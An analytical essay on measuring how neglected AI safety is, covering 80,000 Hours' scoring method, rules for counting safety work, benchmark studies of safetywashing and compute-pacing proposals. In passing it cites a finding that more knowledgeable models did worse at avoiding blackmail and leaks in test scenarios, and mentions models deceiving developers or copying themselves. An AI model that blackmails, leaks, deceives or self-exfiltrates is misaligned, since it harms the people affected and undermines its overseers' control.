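# Accounting for existing resources when measuring how neglected a problem is

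## What the resource total does in a neglectedness score

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. When its members compare problems such as malaria, factory farming and the dangers of artificial intelligence, they usually ask how neglected each one is, meaning how little money and work already go to it. The resource total is the sum of all the money, labour and other inputs that count as going to a problem in a stated period, usually a year. The neglectedness score is a number that rises as this total falls.

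AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, attracted people partly because its resource total looked small. Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) opens with several estimates of that total. Leech wrote that these estimates had helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on, but that he had come to think they were too low.

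### Why earlier effort lowers the value of more

The resource total matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so additional resources tend to achieve less, which economists call diminishing returns. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses the example of Malaria Consortium, a charity that first sends treatments to the regions where malaria is most common and medicine is scarcest. As it raises more money, it moves on to regions with less malaria, where the same sum saves fewer lives.

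The guide also compares prices over time. In the 2000s, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have cost about $300 per life saved, at 2025 prices. Organisations such as Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, have largely taken those opportunities, and today's cheapest life-saving programmes cost around $3,000 per life. The prices are for different types of programme (vaccines then, antimalarial medicines and similar programmes now), so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its speed.

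The score also depends on how quickly returns diminish. 80,000 Hours thinks a logarithmic curve is the most plausible, where every doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. Suppose one problem receives $1 billion a year and another receives $10 billion, and that doubling the money would solve a tenth of either. The first doubling costs $1 billion and the second costs $10 billion, so a dollar achieves ten times as much on the first problem. In general, the value of one more dollar on this curve is proportional to 1 divided by the resource total. 80,000 Hours allows that returns may fall faster or more slowly than this. A score built on this rule would overrate crowded problems if returns fall faster, and underrate them if returns fall more slowly.

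The rule is least reliable for problems that almost nobody works on. With fewer than about 100 people in an area, returns may rise before they fall. Saulius Šimčikas argued in 2020 that a cause can be too neglected, because somebody has to supply the resources to start from nothing. *Neglectedness*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, summarises his point. A low total may also mean that other people looked at the problem and sensibly left it alone. 80,000 Hours accepts this in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the technical account of its method, but replies that society's ways of doing good are far from efficient, so a low total is still a good sign, all else equal.

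### The three factors

Neglectedness can't rank problems by itself, since a problem may be ignored and also trivial, or ignored and hopeless. 80,000 Hours puts two other factors beside it. Scale is the good that would come of solving the whole problem. Solvability is the expected share of the problem that a doubling of the counted resources would solve. Neglectedness then covers how large a proportional increase one extra person or dollar makes. EA Forum's *ITN framework* writes the three as ratios, and their product is the quantity a donor or a job-seeker wants to know:

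> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness, which are older names for the same factors. Holden Karnofsky developed the first version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the quantitative version in late 2014.

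The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. The last ratio depends on the resource total. For a problem that receives $10 million a year, an extra $100,000 increases resources by 1%. For one that receives $100 million, the same gift increases them by 0.1% and does a tenth as much good if the other two factors are equal. The middle ratio also depends on the total, because the total determines how much money a doubling adds.

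*Against neglectedness*, a critical post on the same forum, objects that the middle terms cancel, leaving only the good done and the extra dollar, so their values are irrelevant. The algebra is correct, but in practice people estimate the factors separately because guessing the good done per dollar directly is even harder. They estimate neglectedness from budgets, and solvability mostly from judgement about what more work could achieve. The objection does point to a real risk, since the middle terms cancel only if both use the same resource total.

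### The scoring table

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale because problems differ so much in size. A difference of two points represents a factor of ten. By its figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming. That gap is more than a thousandfold, or about seven points. Because the scores are logarithmic, adding the three is equivalent to multiplying the factors.

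| Score | Full-time staff | Direct annual spending | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | up to 1 | up to $100,000 | up to 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 | $1 million | 10,000 |
| 8 | 100 | $10 million | 100,000 |
| 6 | 1,000 | $100 million | 1 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | $1 billion | 10 million |
| 2 | 100,000 | $10 billion | 100 million |
| 0 | 1 million | $100 billion | 1 billion |

(80,000 Hours heads the first column "Crowdedness Score", although a high score there means an uncrowded problem.) Two of the columns are easier to use as formulas, which also cover the values between the rows:

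> score = 22 − 2 log10(annual dollars)
>
> score = 12 − 2 log10(full-time staff)

Ten million dollars is 10 to the power of 7, so its logarithm is 7 and the score is 22 − (2 × 7) = 8. A hundred million dollars has a logarithm of 8 and scores 6. Thirty million scores about 7. Doubling the resource total lowers the score by about 0.6 points, whatever the starting level.

When the columns give different scores, the rule is to take the lowest, on the reasoning that most of the resources are in that column. This assumes that one full-time worker is equivalent to $100,000 a year. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff, which it scores 4 instead of 6. That looks like a mistake, because in its own table $10 billion scores 2 and $1 billion scores 4.

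80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence that one problem is more effective to work on than another when their summed scores differ by 4 or more, and it treats a difference of 3 or less as closer to a tie. By that standard, ordinary errors in the resource count hardly matter. Getting a budget wrong by 30% moves the neglectedness score by about a quarter of a point. But leaving out a body of work ten times as large as everything in the count moves it by two points, and leaving out a hundred times as much moves it by four, the minimum difference 80,000 Hours requires for reasonable confidence.

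The score also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. A well-chosen narrow problem, such as "combating malaria", tends to look better than a broad one, such as "global health", so someone could manipulate a score by redefining the problem. 80,000 Hours therefore insists on using the same definition for both scale and neglectedness. It would be a mistake, for example, to compare the harm from all disease with the money spent on one disease.

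The top row of the table is rarely used. Even obscure problems usually have some group working on them, and the scorer may not have heard of it, so 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. This effectively caps the score at 10. It also avoids a mathematical difficulty, because the formula rises without limit as spending approaches zero. *Against neglectedness* points out the same difficulty with solvability. If nobody has worked on a problem, the first dollar is an infinite percentage increase, so the ratio is undefined.

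The drawback of the floor is that a problem with no known funding gets the same score of 10 as one with a documented $1 million. The floor also guards only against small amounts of unseen work. Once a scorer has found $10 million in budgets, the floor changes nothing, however much related work the search has missed.

### What "direct" leaves open

The spending column of the table covers only *direct* spending. By this, 80,000 Hours means money for the work of groups consciously focused on the problem, and it usually leaves out indirect effort, which people make for other reasons but which also helps. People disagree about which efforts count as direct in AI safety, and two statements from 2017 depend heavily on the answer.

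Seb Farquhar produced one of them, a table of spending in the field. It appeared on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and as a guest post on AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). His total for 2017 was $9.09 million, a forecast based on what he called "a very loose guess". He included organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) from machines far more intelligent than people. He counted projects that described themselves as focused on AI safety or that people in the field identified to him as such. Where an organisation spent only part of its time on the subject, he estimated the share.

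Farquhar said that he did not count near-term AI policy or anyone working on verification (checking that a system meets its specification), auditing or transparency "for other reasons". He left these out partly because research in mainstream computer science is much harder to assess for relevance and its budget figures are harder to get. Smaller choices about what to count within the field made little difference to the score. His pie chart for the same year shows $10.5 million, partly because it adds an assumed $1 million for a group that trains people in rationality. The two totals give scores of 8.1 and 8.0.

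The other statement is a headcount from 80,000 Hours' 2017 profile of the problem, in which Robert Wiblin estimated that "fewer than 100 people in the world" were working on how to make AI safe. He also put global spending on AI safety that year at $9 million, which is very likely Farquhar's forecast, and compared it with more than 100 times as much spent on speeding up the development of machine intelligence. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) had put the funding at "well under $10 million a year". Wiblin used $10 million for scoring and so gave AI safety 8 out of 12 for neglectedness. Adding 15 out of 16 for scale and 4 out of 8 for solvability gave a total of 27.

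A headcount of a hundred full-time staff gives a score of 8, the same as the spending figure does. This match is weaker support than it looks because both counts leave out university researchers whose work bears on AI safety but goes by another name. Leech quotes both figures and objects to this omission, arguing that academics in adjacent areas contribute at least on the same order as the people already counted. If they contribute an equal amount, the resource total doubles and the score drops from 8 to 7.4. Leech thought correcting for the omission would probably not change the problem's priority. If the related work came to a hundred times the direct total, the score would be 4.

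The field is much larger now, and who counts as part of it is still disputed. *Loss of control*, 80,000 Hours' current profile of the risk that AI systems escape human direction, cites the organisation's 2022 estimate that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and a 2025 analysis that found 1,100. 80,000 Hours suspects that 1,100 is an undercount, because the analysis covered only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks, not all of them on loss of control. Under the staff formula, 1,100 people score 5.9. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the score is 5.0, and a good part of that difference comes from who counts as working on the problem.

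## Deciding which work counts

Anyone counting the resources for AI safety has to define the limits of the problem and say which work is part of the effort to solve it before adding up any budgets. The counting rule is the stated test for including spending and labour in the total.

### Where the problem ends

People use "AI safety" in at least three senses. In the narrowest, it means preventing loss of control over AI systems. A wider sense includes preventing any kind of AI catastrophe, such as a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen or a small group using AI to seize power. The widest sense covers preventing all harm from AI, including discrimination by hiring software.

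Researchers often use the widest of the three definitions. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of how AI researchers measure safety, included tests for racial and gender bias alongside tests of what a model knows about biological and chemical weapons. Fairness researchers count under that definition but mostly not under the other two.

Widening the problem can only raise the resource total, because the wider total includes everything in the narrower one. Suppose, with invented figures, that $100 million a year goes to preventing loss of control, $300 million to preventing AI catastrophes of all kinds, and $3 billion to reducing every harm from AI. On the 80,000 Hours scale these score 6.0, 5.0 and 3.0. The narrowest problem looks the most neglected, but it also covers the least harm, so the three points are not a reason to prefer it. What matters is whether it has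 a larger share of the harm than of the resources. With logarithmic returns and equal solvability:

> value of a dollar on the part ÷ value of a dollar on the whole = share of the harm ÷ share of the resources

If loss of control accounts for half the expected harm and receives a tenth of the money, a dollar spent on it does five times as much good as the average dollar spent on the whole problem, which adds about 1.4 points to its score. If it accounts for a tenth of both, the narrow definition gains two points for neglectedness but loses two for scale, so the total stays the same.

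The formula treats the parts as separate, but in AI they often overlap. Better security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run) hinders both a terrorist who wants to steal the model and a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. Someone who counted only money earmarked for loss of control would miss that security work.

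*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors and Amber Dawn, 2023) proposes counting resources for each solution instead of each problem. It points out that the world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction of that on limiting the famine that would follow. ALLFED, which studies foods that don't depend on sunlight, is one of the few groups working on the famine. The paper also notes that 80,000 Hours had illustrated neglectedness with the mass immunisation of children, which is a solution to disease rather than a problem itself.

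The same could easily happen in AI safety. If most of the money went to filters that block harmful requests, the total would be large even if hardly anyone worked on detecting models that deceive their developers.

Linsefors and Amber Dawn concede that solutions are harder to list than problems, that nobody has yet thought of some of them, and that scale and solvability no longer fit neatly once neglectedness applies to a solution. They also describe solutions as fractal, since each one raises its own problem of how to carry it out. A determined scorer can therefore keep subdividing until something looks neglected. Finding a solution nobody is working on is also weaker evidence of an opportunity than finding a problem nobody is working on, because people working on the problem have probably considered that solution, and some will have passed over it because they thought it wouldn't work.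 The breakdown by solution is therefore most useful after counting the resources for the whole problem.

### Four rules tried on four cases

Even when the boundary is fixed, people can disagree about which work falls inside it. Under a motive rule, work counts if the people doing it intend to solve the problem. Under a content rule, it counts if it addresses the problem's technical questions, whatever the reason for doing it. Under an effect rule, it counts if it reduces the risk, and under a counterfactual rule, it counts if it would not have happened anyway.

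The table applies each rule to four cases, assuming the problem is how to prevent any AI catastrophe. The interpretability team studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The entries are judgements, and a reasonable person could reverse several of them.

| Case | Motive | Content | Effect | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability team at an AI company | Yes, for members who want to prevent a catastrophe | Yes | Only if someone uses the findings to make models safer | In part, since the company also wants to debug its models |
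| Fairness researcher | No | In part, where the methods carry over | Probably small | No |
| Misuse filter sold as part of a product | Mixed | Yes, for the part that blocks catastrophic uses | Yes, unless dangerous users can switch to another model | Mostly no, if customers or the law demand a filter |
| Regulator's enforcement staff | Yes, if preventing catastrophes is part of their job | No, since they enforce rules and do not do research | Possibly large | Yes, if the law exists because of the risk |

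Whether each of the four cases counts depends on the rule. If we widened the problem to include all harms from AI, the fairness researcher's work would count under every rule, subject to the usual doubts about its effect.

80,000 Hours uses a motive rule when it counts direct effort, and Seb Farquhar used a similar rule in his 2017 table of spending. The rule is practical because organisations state their aims in mission statements and grant applications. Two people applying it will produce similar lists without having to predict which research will succeed.

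But intentions don't determine which opportunities remain. An engineer who fixes a security hole leaves one fewer to fix, whether the motive was a bonus or saving humanity. It is also unclear whose intentions should count. Suppose seven of the ten people on an interpretability team joined because they fear a catastrophe, three enjoy the science, and the executive who pays for them all wants a more reliable product. The team could count as seven people, ten or none, depending on how intentions are assessed.

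A rule that counts work by its motive is also the easiest to game, because researchers only have to change how they describe their work. Ren and colleagues describe researchers who present work that mostly advances capabilities as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. They also describe "safety by association", where work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is labeled safety by default, even if the same paper with other authors would pass for ordinary capabilities research.

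A content rule doesn't require guessing at anyone's state of mind, and an outsider can apply it by reading what people publish. It would include the university researchers whom Gavin Leech thought the early counts wrongly left out. But someone has to write the list of technical questions, and a broad list can cover much of computer science. Researchers can also game the rule by adding a paragraph about safety to the introduction of a paper they would have written anyway. A purely technical list leaves out the regulator's staff, however much they do to reduce the risk.

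Reading publications to decide which work counts leaves out unpublished work. In the post *Labs' unpublishable alignment science* (2026), Daniel Tan suspects that AI companies have a body of research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) that they can never release, because it is too close to commercial secrets about post-training. Post-training is the stage at which a company shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. The only sign Tan offers for this conjecture is how little detail Anthropic gave in a post about shaping the motivations of its AI model, Claude. If he is right, a count based on publications will miss a lot of work that makes models both safer and more useful.

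An effect rule is closest to what a donor wants to know, and it handles the filter and the regulator sensibly. But nobody can yet observe how much a line of research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so the person counting has to settle the field's central disagreements first. Failed research also counts for nothing under this rule, although it used up money and showed others what not to try. Counting *expected* effects solves that problem but makes the total depend on the counter's own forecasts. The same effect might also be counted twice. If ten inspectors cause companies to hire two hundred compliance staff, the reduction in risk belongs to both groups together.

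Under an effect rule, people can cheat by choosing a flattering measure. Ren and colleagues say that companies often present advances in capability as progress on safety by reporting scores that rise with both. Some measures also reward behaviour that has nothing to do with safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

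A counterfactual rule counts only work that would not have happened in a world where nobody worried about AI catastrophe. A funder should reason this way when deciding whether a grant would add anything, but the rule is wrong for the resource total. The total matters because earlier work takes the best opportunities, whether or not that work would have happened anyway. If commercial pressure alone has already produced a good filter against requests for help with pathogens, a donor's next dollar has to go to something less valuable. The rule also makes exaggeration easy, because nobody can observe the alternative world. A company applying for a subsidy can say that it would otherwise close its safety team, and this claim is hard to disprove.

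The content rule seems the best fit in principle for measuring how crowded a problem is, because it approximates the opportunities already taken without requiring a forecast of which research will pay off. The motive rule gives a smaller total that other people can reproduce. It makes sense to report that total first, then list separately the work that the content rule would add, so that readers who disagree with the choice of rule can correct the total without starting again.

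### Work that makes AI both safer and more capable

Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more. Much of it has nothing to do with safety, and some safety research adds little to capability. Dual-purpose work improves both safety and capability, and none of the four rules handles it well.

Training from human feedback is a standard example of work that makes AI both safer and more useful. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model a better assistant. As Ren and colleagues note, people prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to satisfy people partly means training it to be more intelligent. Improving robustness, the ability to keep working on unusual or hostile inputs, also has both effects. A driverless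 car that can recognise a stop sign covered in snow is both safer and a better product.

There are three simple ways to treat dual-purpose work, and the choice matters most when that work has a larger budget than the rest of the field. For example, a hypothetical field might spend $100 million on work that serves only safety and $200 million on dual-purpose work.

| Treatment of dual-purpose work | Resource total | Neglectedness score |
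|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | $100 million | 6.0 |
| Count half | $200 million | 5.4 |
| Count it whole | $300 million | 5.0 |

The argument for fully counting work that has both safety and commercial benefits is that the commercial benefit doesn't make the safety improvement any smaller. If training from human feedback has already fixed the easy failures, donors no longer need to fix them. Taken literally, however, this argument lets a company count the whole cost of training a chatbot as safety spending because the training also made the chatbot behave somewhat better.

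Leaving it out closes that loophole. Ren and colleagues also argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow. If ordinary development will fix a flaw anyway, they think researchers can do more good elsewhere. This is good advice about where to work next, but a poor reason to exclude past work from a count, because the flaw is fixed even if ordinary development fixed it.

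Counting part of a programme that serves both safety and other purposes is the obvious compromise, but it requires a way to choose the fraction. Farquhar's method of splitting an organisation's time works when staff do safety work and other work at separate times. It doesn't work for training from human feedback, which serves both purposes at once. A better basis would be the cost of getting the same safety improvement on its own. If a $50 million training programme produced an improvement that a separate safety project could have achieved for $10 million, a fifth of the programme would count. These figures would be rough, but a donor could use them to estimate how much safety work the programme has made unnecessary.

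### Subtracting capabilities work

Some people see capabilities work as effort against safety because it brings dangerous systems closer. On that view, a fair count would subtract it from safety work. Robert Wiblin compared the two in his 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours, but he did not subtract capabilities work when he scored the problem.

Subtraction breaks the scoring formula when it brings the total to zero. If the invented field above faces $10 billion of capabilities spending, and each capabilities dollar cancels three cents of safety work, the full $300 million disappears and the formula gives no score. If each dollar cancels two cents, $100 million remains and the score is 6, so the result depends on a one-cent difference in a guess.

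Capabilities spending makes the problem larger or more urgent, and may make it harder to solve, so it belongs in the estimates of scale and solvability. A resource total reflects how far earlier researchers have used up the opportunities for safety work, and capabilities spending doesn't make those opportunities available again.

A model by the economist Li Gan also suggests that the two kinds of work don't cancel one for one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose. If extra computing power for safety comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it comes from capability research, safety knowledge has longer to build up before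 each new capability arrives, but society also spends longer exposed to the systems it already has.

In a version of the model where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving a large amount of compute from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51%. The best rule Gan tried that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better for the same loss of service. If capability research were simply negative safety research, cutting it should have helped a good deal more. These results come from a calibrated model, not data about real companies. Gan also found that committing compute to safety before anyone knows which safety methods will work does little harm, unless the safety work also advances capability. So both someone allocating compute and someone counting existing safety resources need to know how much of the safety budget serves both purposes.

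A sensible approach is to list capabilities spending separately, next to the safety total, as Wiblin did. Readers can then see how far apart the two totals are, and the formula still works.

### How far safety scores track capability

*Safetywashing* is still the main attempt to measure how much safety and capability overlap. Ren and colleagues use the word to mean presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else. They asked whether the field's safety benchmarks (standard tests that score each model) measured anything different from general ability.

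They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, then calculated how closely each benchmark's ranking of the models agreed with the ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

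For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with *each other*, and Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers people prefer | LMSYS Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
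| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Robustness to tricky text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Avoiding social bias | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The preference benchmarks, the closest of these to a test of training from human feedback, behaved almost exactly like capability benchmarks. Scores on older robustness tests, which used confusing text or unusual photographs, rose with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) did not. More capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, so greater capability did not make models safer in every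 respect.

A counting rule based on benchmark scores could accept or reject the same research on calibration depending on which metric the researchers reported. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration in language models with the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. When they measured calibration error alone, the correlation was 20.1%. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score also rewards a model for being right more often.

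These percentages don't justify discounting work, for example by counting only a fifth of the work on human preferences. They compare finished models that differ in size and training data, and they don't show how much a year of someone's research added to safety or capability. A technique might greatly improve truthfulness in any given model even though larger models are also more truthful. Researchers can check for this by comparing results on the same model, a practice that Ren and colleagues acknowledge but think people abandon too easily. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't show whether a benchmark is any good. They did not cover transparency research because it lacks established benchmarks, so the study doesn't settle how to count the interpretability team's work.

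The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and later work complicates its findings. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models acting as agents turn to harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% in the units above) between the models' safety and their ratings for general quality on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). This fits the 2024 finding that tests of behavior tend to track capability less than tests of knowledge do.

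Wang and colleagues ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and the choice of metric again made a large difference. On R-Judge, a balanced measure of accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 with just the first nine models. Such a large change is a reason for caution about the whole method, because even the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are a small sample. Wang and colleagues also found that models with more knowledge did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44.

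Together, these studies give good reason to distrust the word "safety" on a benchmark, but they don't show what fraction of a dual-purpose budget to count.

### Two classifications built to limit capabilities work

The same boundary became a practical matter for a different reason in November 2026, when several researchers were proposing to "pace" AI development, meaning to delay more capable systems by limiting the compute that companies use to improve them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggested that companies start by regularly reporting how they use their compute, for example on AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation.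 Such reports could be valuable for a neglectedness count, but only if their categories suit that purpose.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. That should remain true even if companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the restriction. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

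They observe that calling everything an AI company does "capabilities" would meet all three requirements. They prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and for serving outsiders, which they think spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. But they would rather label harmless work "capabilities" than let through work that speeds up AI. If their definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest, as one simplification, no longer exempting narrow safety activities, which would put even plain safety research under "capabilities". They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible.

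Dean and Larsen (2026) draw a similar line in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They count compute as "capabilities" if it has *any* positive effect on capabilities, explicitly including work that also benefits safety. Their main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using AI internally for any of these. "Non-capabilities R&D" is research compute with minimal side effects on capabilities. They admit that a crisp definition is hard, but say the exact wording matters little so long as companies can't use the exempt category to advance capabilities much.

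Their illustration of a company's report looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |

The capabilities total is 66% because Dean and Larsen include the customer use that the company trains on. These shares are illustrative and were not measured at any company. The blog version of the proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026) also shows the kind of allocation they would prefer, with capabilities R&D down to 19%, and non-capabilities R&D and misuse classifiers up to 11% each.

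When the aim is to limit capabilities work, it makes sense to err toward counting doubtful projects as capabilities. A company under a cap has an incentive to describe its experiments as safety research. Dean and Larsen list misclassification among the ways of cheating that worry them most, though they note that it can happen without deliberate deception. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to devote a set share of their compute to safety research. That would strengthen the incentive, because relabelling existing work would be the easiest way to comply. If a pacing rule wrongly counts a safety project as capabilities, the company loses some room for useful research, but the opposite mistake lets it keep accelerating under a cap that was supposed to stop it.

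A neglectedness count has no such reason to favor one kind of error over the other. Leaving out real safety work makes the problem look more neglected than it is and attracts too many people and too much money, while including work that does nothing for safety drives people and money away. A count that used either definition would treat every dual-purpose project as capabilities work and so understate safety effort.

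In the illustrative report, counting only non-capabilities R&D would credit the company with 4% of its compute. Adding the misuse classifiers, which a content rule would include if they blocked catastrophic uses, doubles that to 8% and lowers the company's neglectedness score by 0.6 points. If a tenth of the capabilities R&D also has a real safety benefit, as training from human feedback and robustness research might, counting that tenth in full adds another 6.4 percentage points. The total is then 14.4%, or 3.6 times the original figure, and the score is 1.1 points lower than it was at 4%.

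A count that borrowed these categories would still miss work that uses hardly any compute. Westover and Sheffield can reasonably ignore theorists, policy analysts and regulators' inspectors, because whether they are classed as "capabilities" or "safety" makes little difference to a compute cap. But they may be a large part of the field in a count of people and money. The categories can also include too much, because research with little effect on capabilities, such as improving the layout of a chatbot's screen, may have nothing to do with safety.

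Dean and Larsen want each report to describe a number of non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they use. If companies described a random sample of their *capabilities* projects in the same way, outsiders could estimate how much dual-purpose work that larger category contains and apply whichever counting rule they preferred.

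## Keeping the count consistent with the estimate of solvability

Every workable counting rule leaves out some useful work. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, which leaves out a lot, but it argues that this doesn't harm comparisons between problems.

80,000 Hours uses ageing as an example. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, yet only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its causes rather than treat consequences such as cancer and stroke. Counting only direct effort therefore makes ageing look highly neglected. But general biomedical research gets far more money, and parts of it help by answering related questions or developing better methods. 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on preventing ageing probably comes from this indirect effort.

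The argument for leaving indirect effort out has four steps:

1. Indirect effort is hard to measure, and it is even harder to judge how useful it is for the problem in question. The resource total should therefore normally cover direct effort alone.
2. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling *that same direct effort* would solve.
3. Where other groups have already tried many of the promising approaches for their own reasons, doubling direct effort will solve less, so solvability should be lower.
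4. Leaving out indirect effort makes the neglectedness score too high, but the lower solvability score makes up for it.

80,000 Hours adds that a scorer could instead count all effort, weighted by how well it is directed at the problem. This should give roughly the same answer if the scorer uses the weighted total for both factors.

### Testing the argument with numbers

A simple model of logarithmic returns can check this:

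> progress = k × ln(D + wI)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, D is direct effort, I is indirect effort, and k is larger for easier problems. The weight w is the value of a dollar of indirect effort compared with a dollar of direct effort, and estimating it is a separate task.

Suppose that D is $100 million a year, I is $10 billion and w is 0.05. The indirect effort is worth $500 million of direct effort, so the effective total is $600 million. Doubling direct effort raises that total to $700 million and solves 0.154k of the problem, or 1.54k per billion dollars. Doubling both direct and indirect effort raises it to $1.2 billion and solves 0.693k, or 1.16k per billion dollars of effective effort. The two answers differ by a factor of 1.33, which is 0.25 points on the 80,000 Hours scale.

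The two answers differ only because a doubling is a large step. Doubling all the effort goes further into diminishing returns than doubling only the direct part, so the average added dollar achieves less. If the scorer imagined a 1% increase instead, the two answers would agree to within half a percent. Even with a doubling, the gap on this curve is at most about 0.32 points, however large the indirect effort is. So the argument holds in this model, as long as the scorer is consistent.

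The table also shows the effect of counting one kind of effort but imagining a doubling of the other. With k set at 0.1, doubling all effort solves about 7% of the problem. 80,000 Hours gives a solvability score of 8 if a doubling would solve the whole problem, and subtracts two points for each tenfold drop in the share solved.

| Effort counted | Effort doubled | Progress per $1 billion | Neglectedness | Solvability | Sum |
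|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, $100 million | Direct | 1.54k | 6.0 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| All, $600 million | All | 1.16k | 4.4 | 5.7 | 10.1 |
| Direct, $100 million | All | 6.93k | 6.0 | 5.7 | 11.7 |
| All, $600 million | Direct | 0.26k | 4.4 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

A scorer who counts only the $100 million of direct effort, but estimates solvability by imagining that all $600 million of effort doubles, credits $100 million with progress that would take $600 million. The result is six times the figure they would get by counting all effort in both steps, an error of about 1.6 points. If the indirect effort were worth a hundred times the direct effort, as it might be for ageing, the same mistake would add four points, enough on its own to make one problem look clearly better than another.

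The mistake is easy to make because 80,000 Hours defines solvability in two ways in the same article, first as the effect of doubling "the resources dedicated to solving this problem" and later of doubling "direct effort". A reader who remembers the first wording may well picture the whole field doubling.

### Solvability is a guess

The consistency argument works only if someone lowers the solvability score when there is a lot of indirect effort. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score. It also says that when progress depends on new techniques, the scores usually come from judgement calls, ideally based on a survey of experts. But an expert asked "how solvable is this?" will probably think about how hard the problem is, which is k in the model. Estimating how much another $100 million of direct work would add to $10 billion of related work is a different and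 more unusual task.

80,000 Hours mentions that many scientists believe ageing is a very hard problem to solve. That would be a reason for a low solvability score even if biomedical research did not exist. A scorer who counts only the specialist institutes has to lower the score further, because biomedical researchers have already tried many of the promising approaches.

The organisation's rules of thumb for solvability don't prompt the scorer to make this second deduction. A scorer following them looks for proven and cost-effective interventions, promising ones that are cheap to test, long shots with huge potential benefits, and theoretical reasons to expect progress, such as a good track record in a related area. A large and successful neighbouring field could therefore raise the score. 80,000 Hours warns separately that indirect work should lower it, but a scorer working through the list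 could easily forget this.

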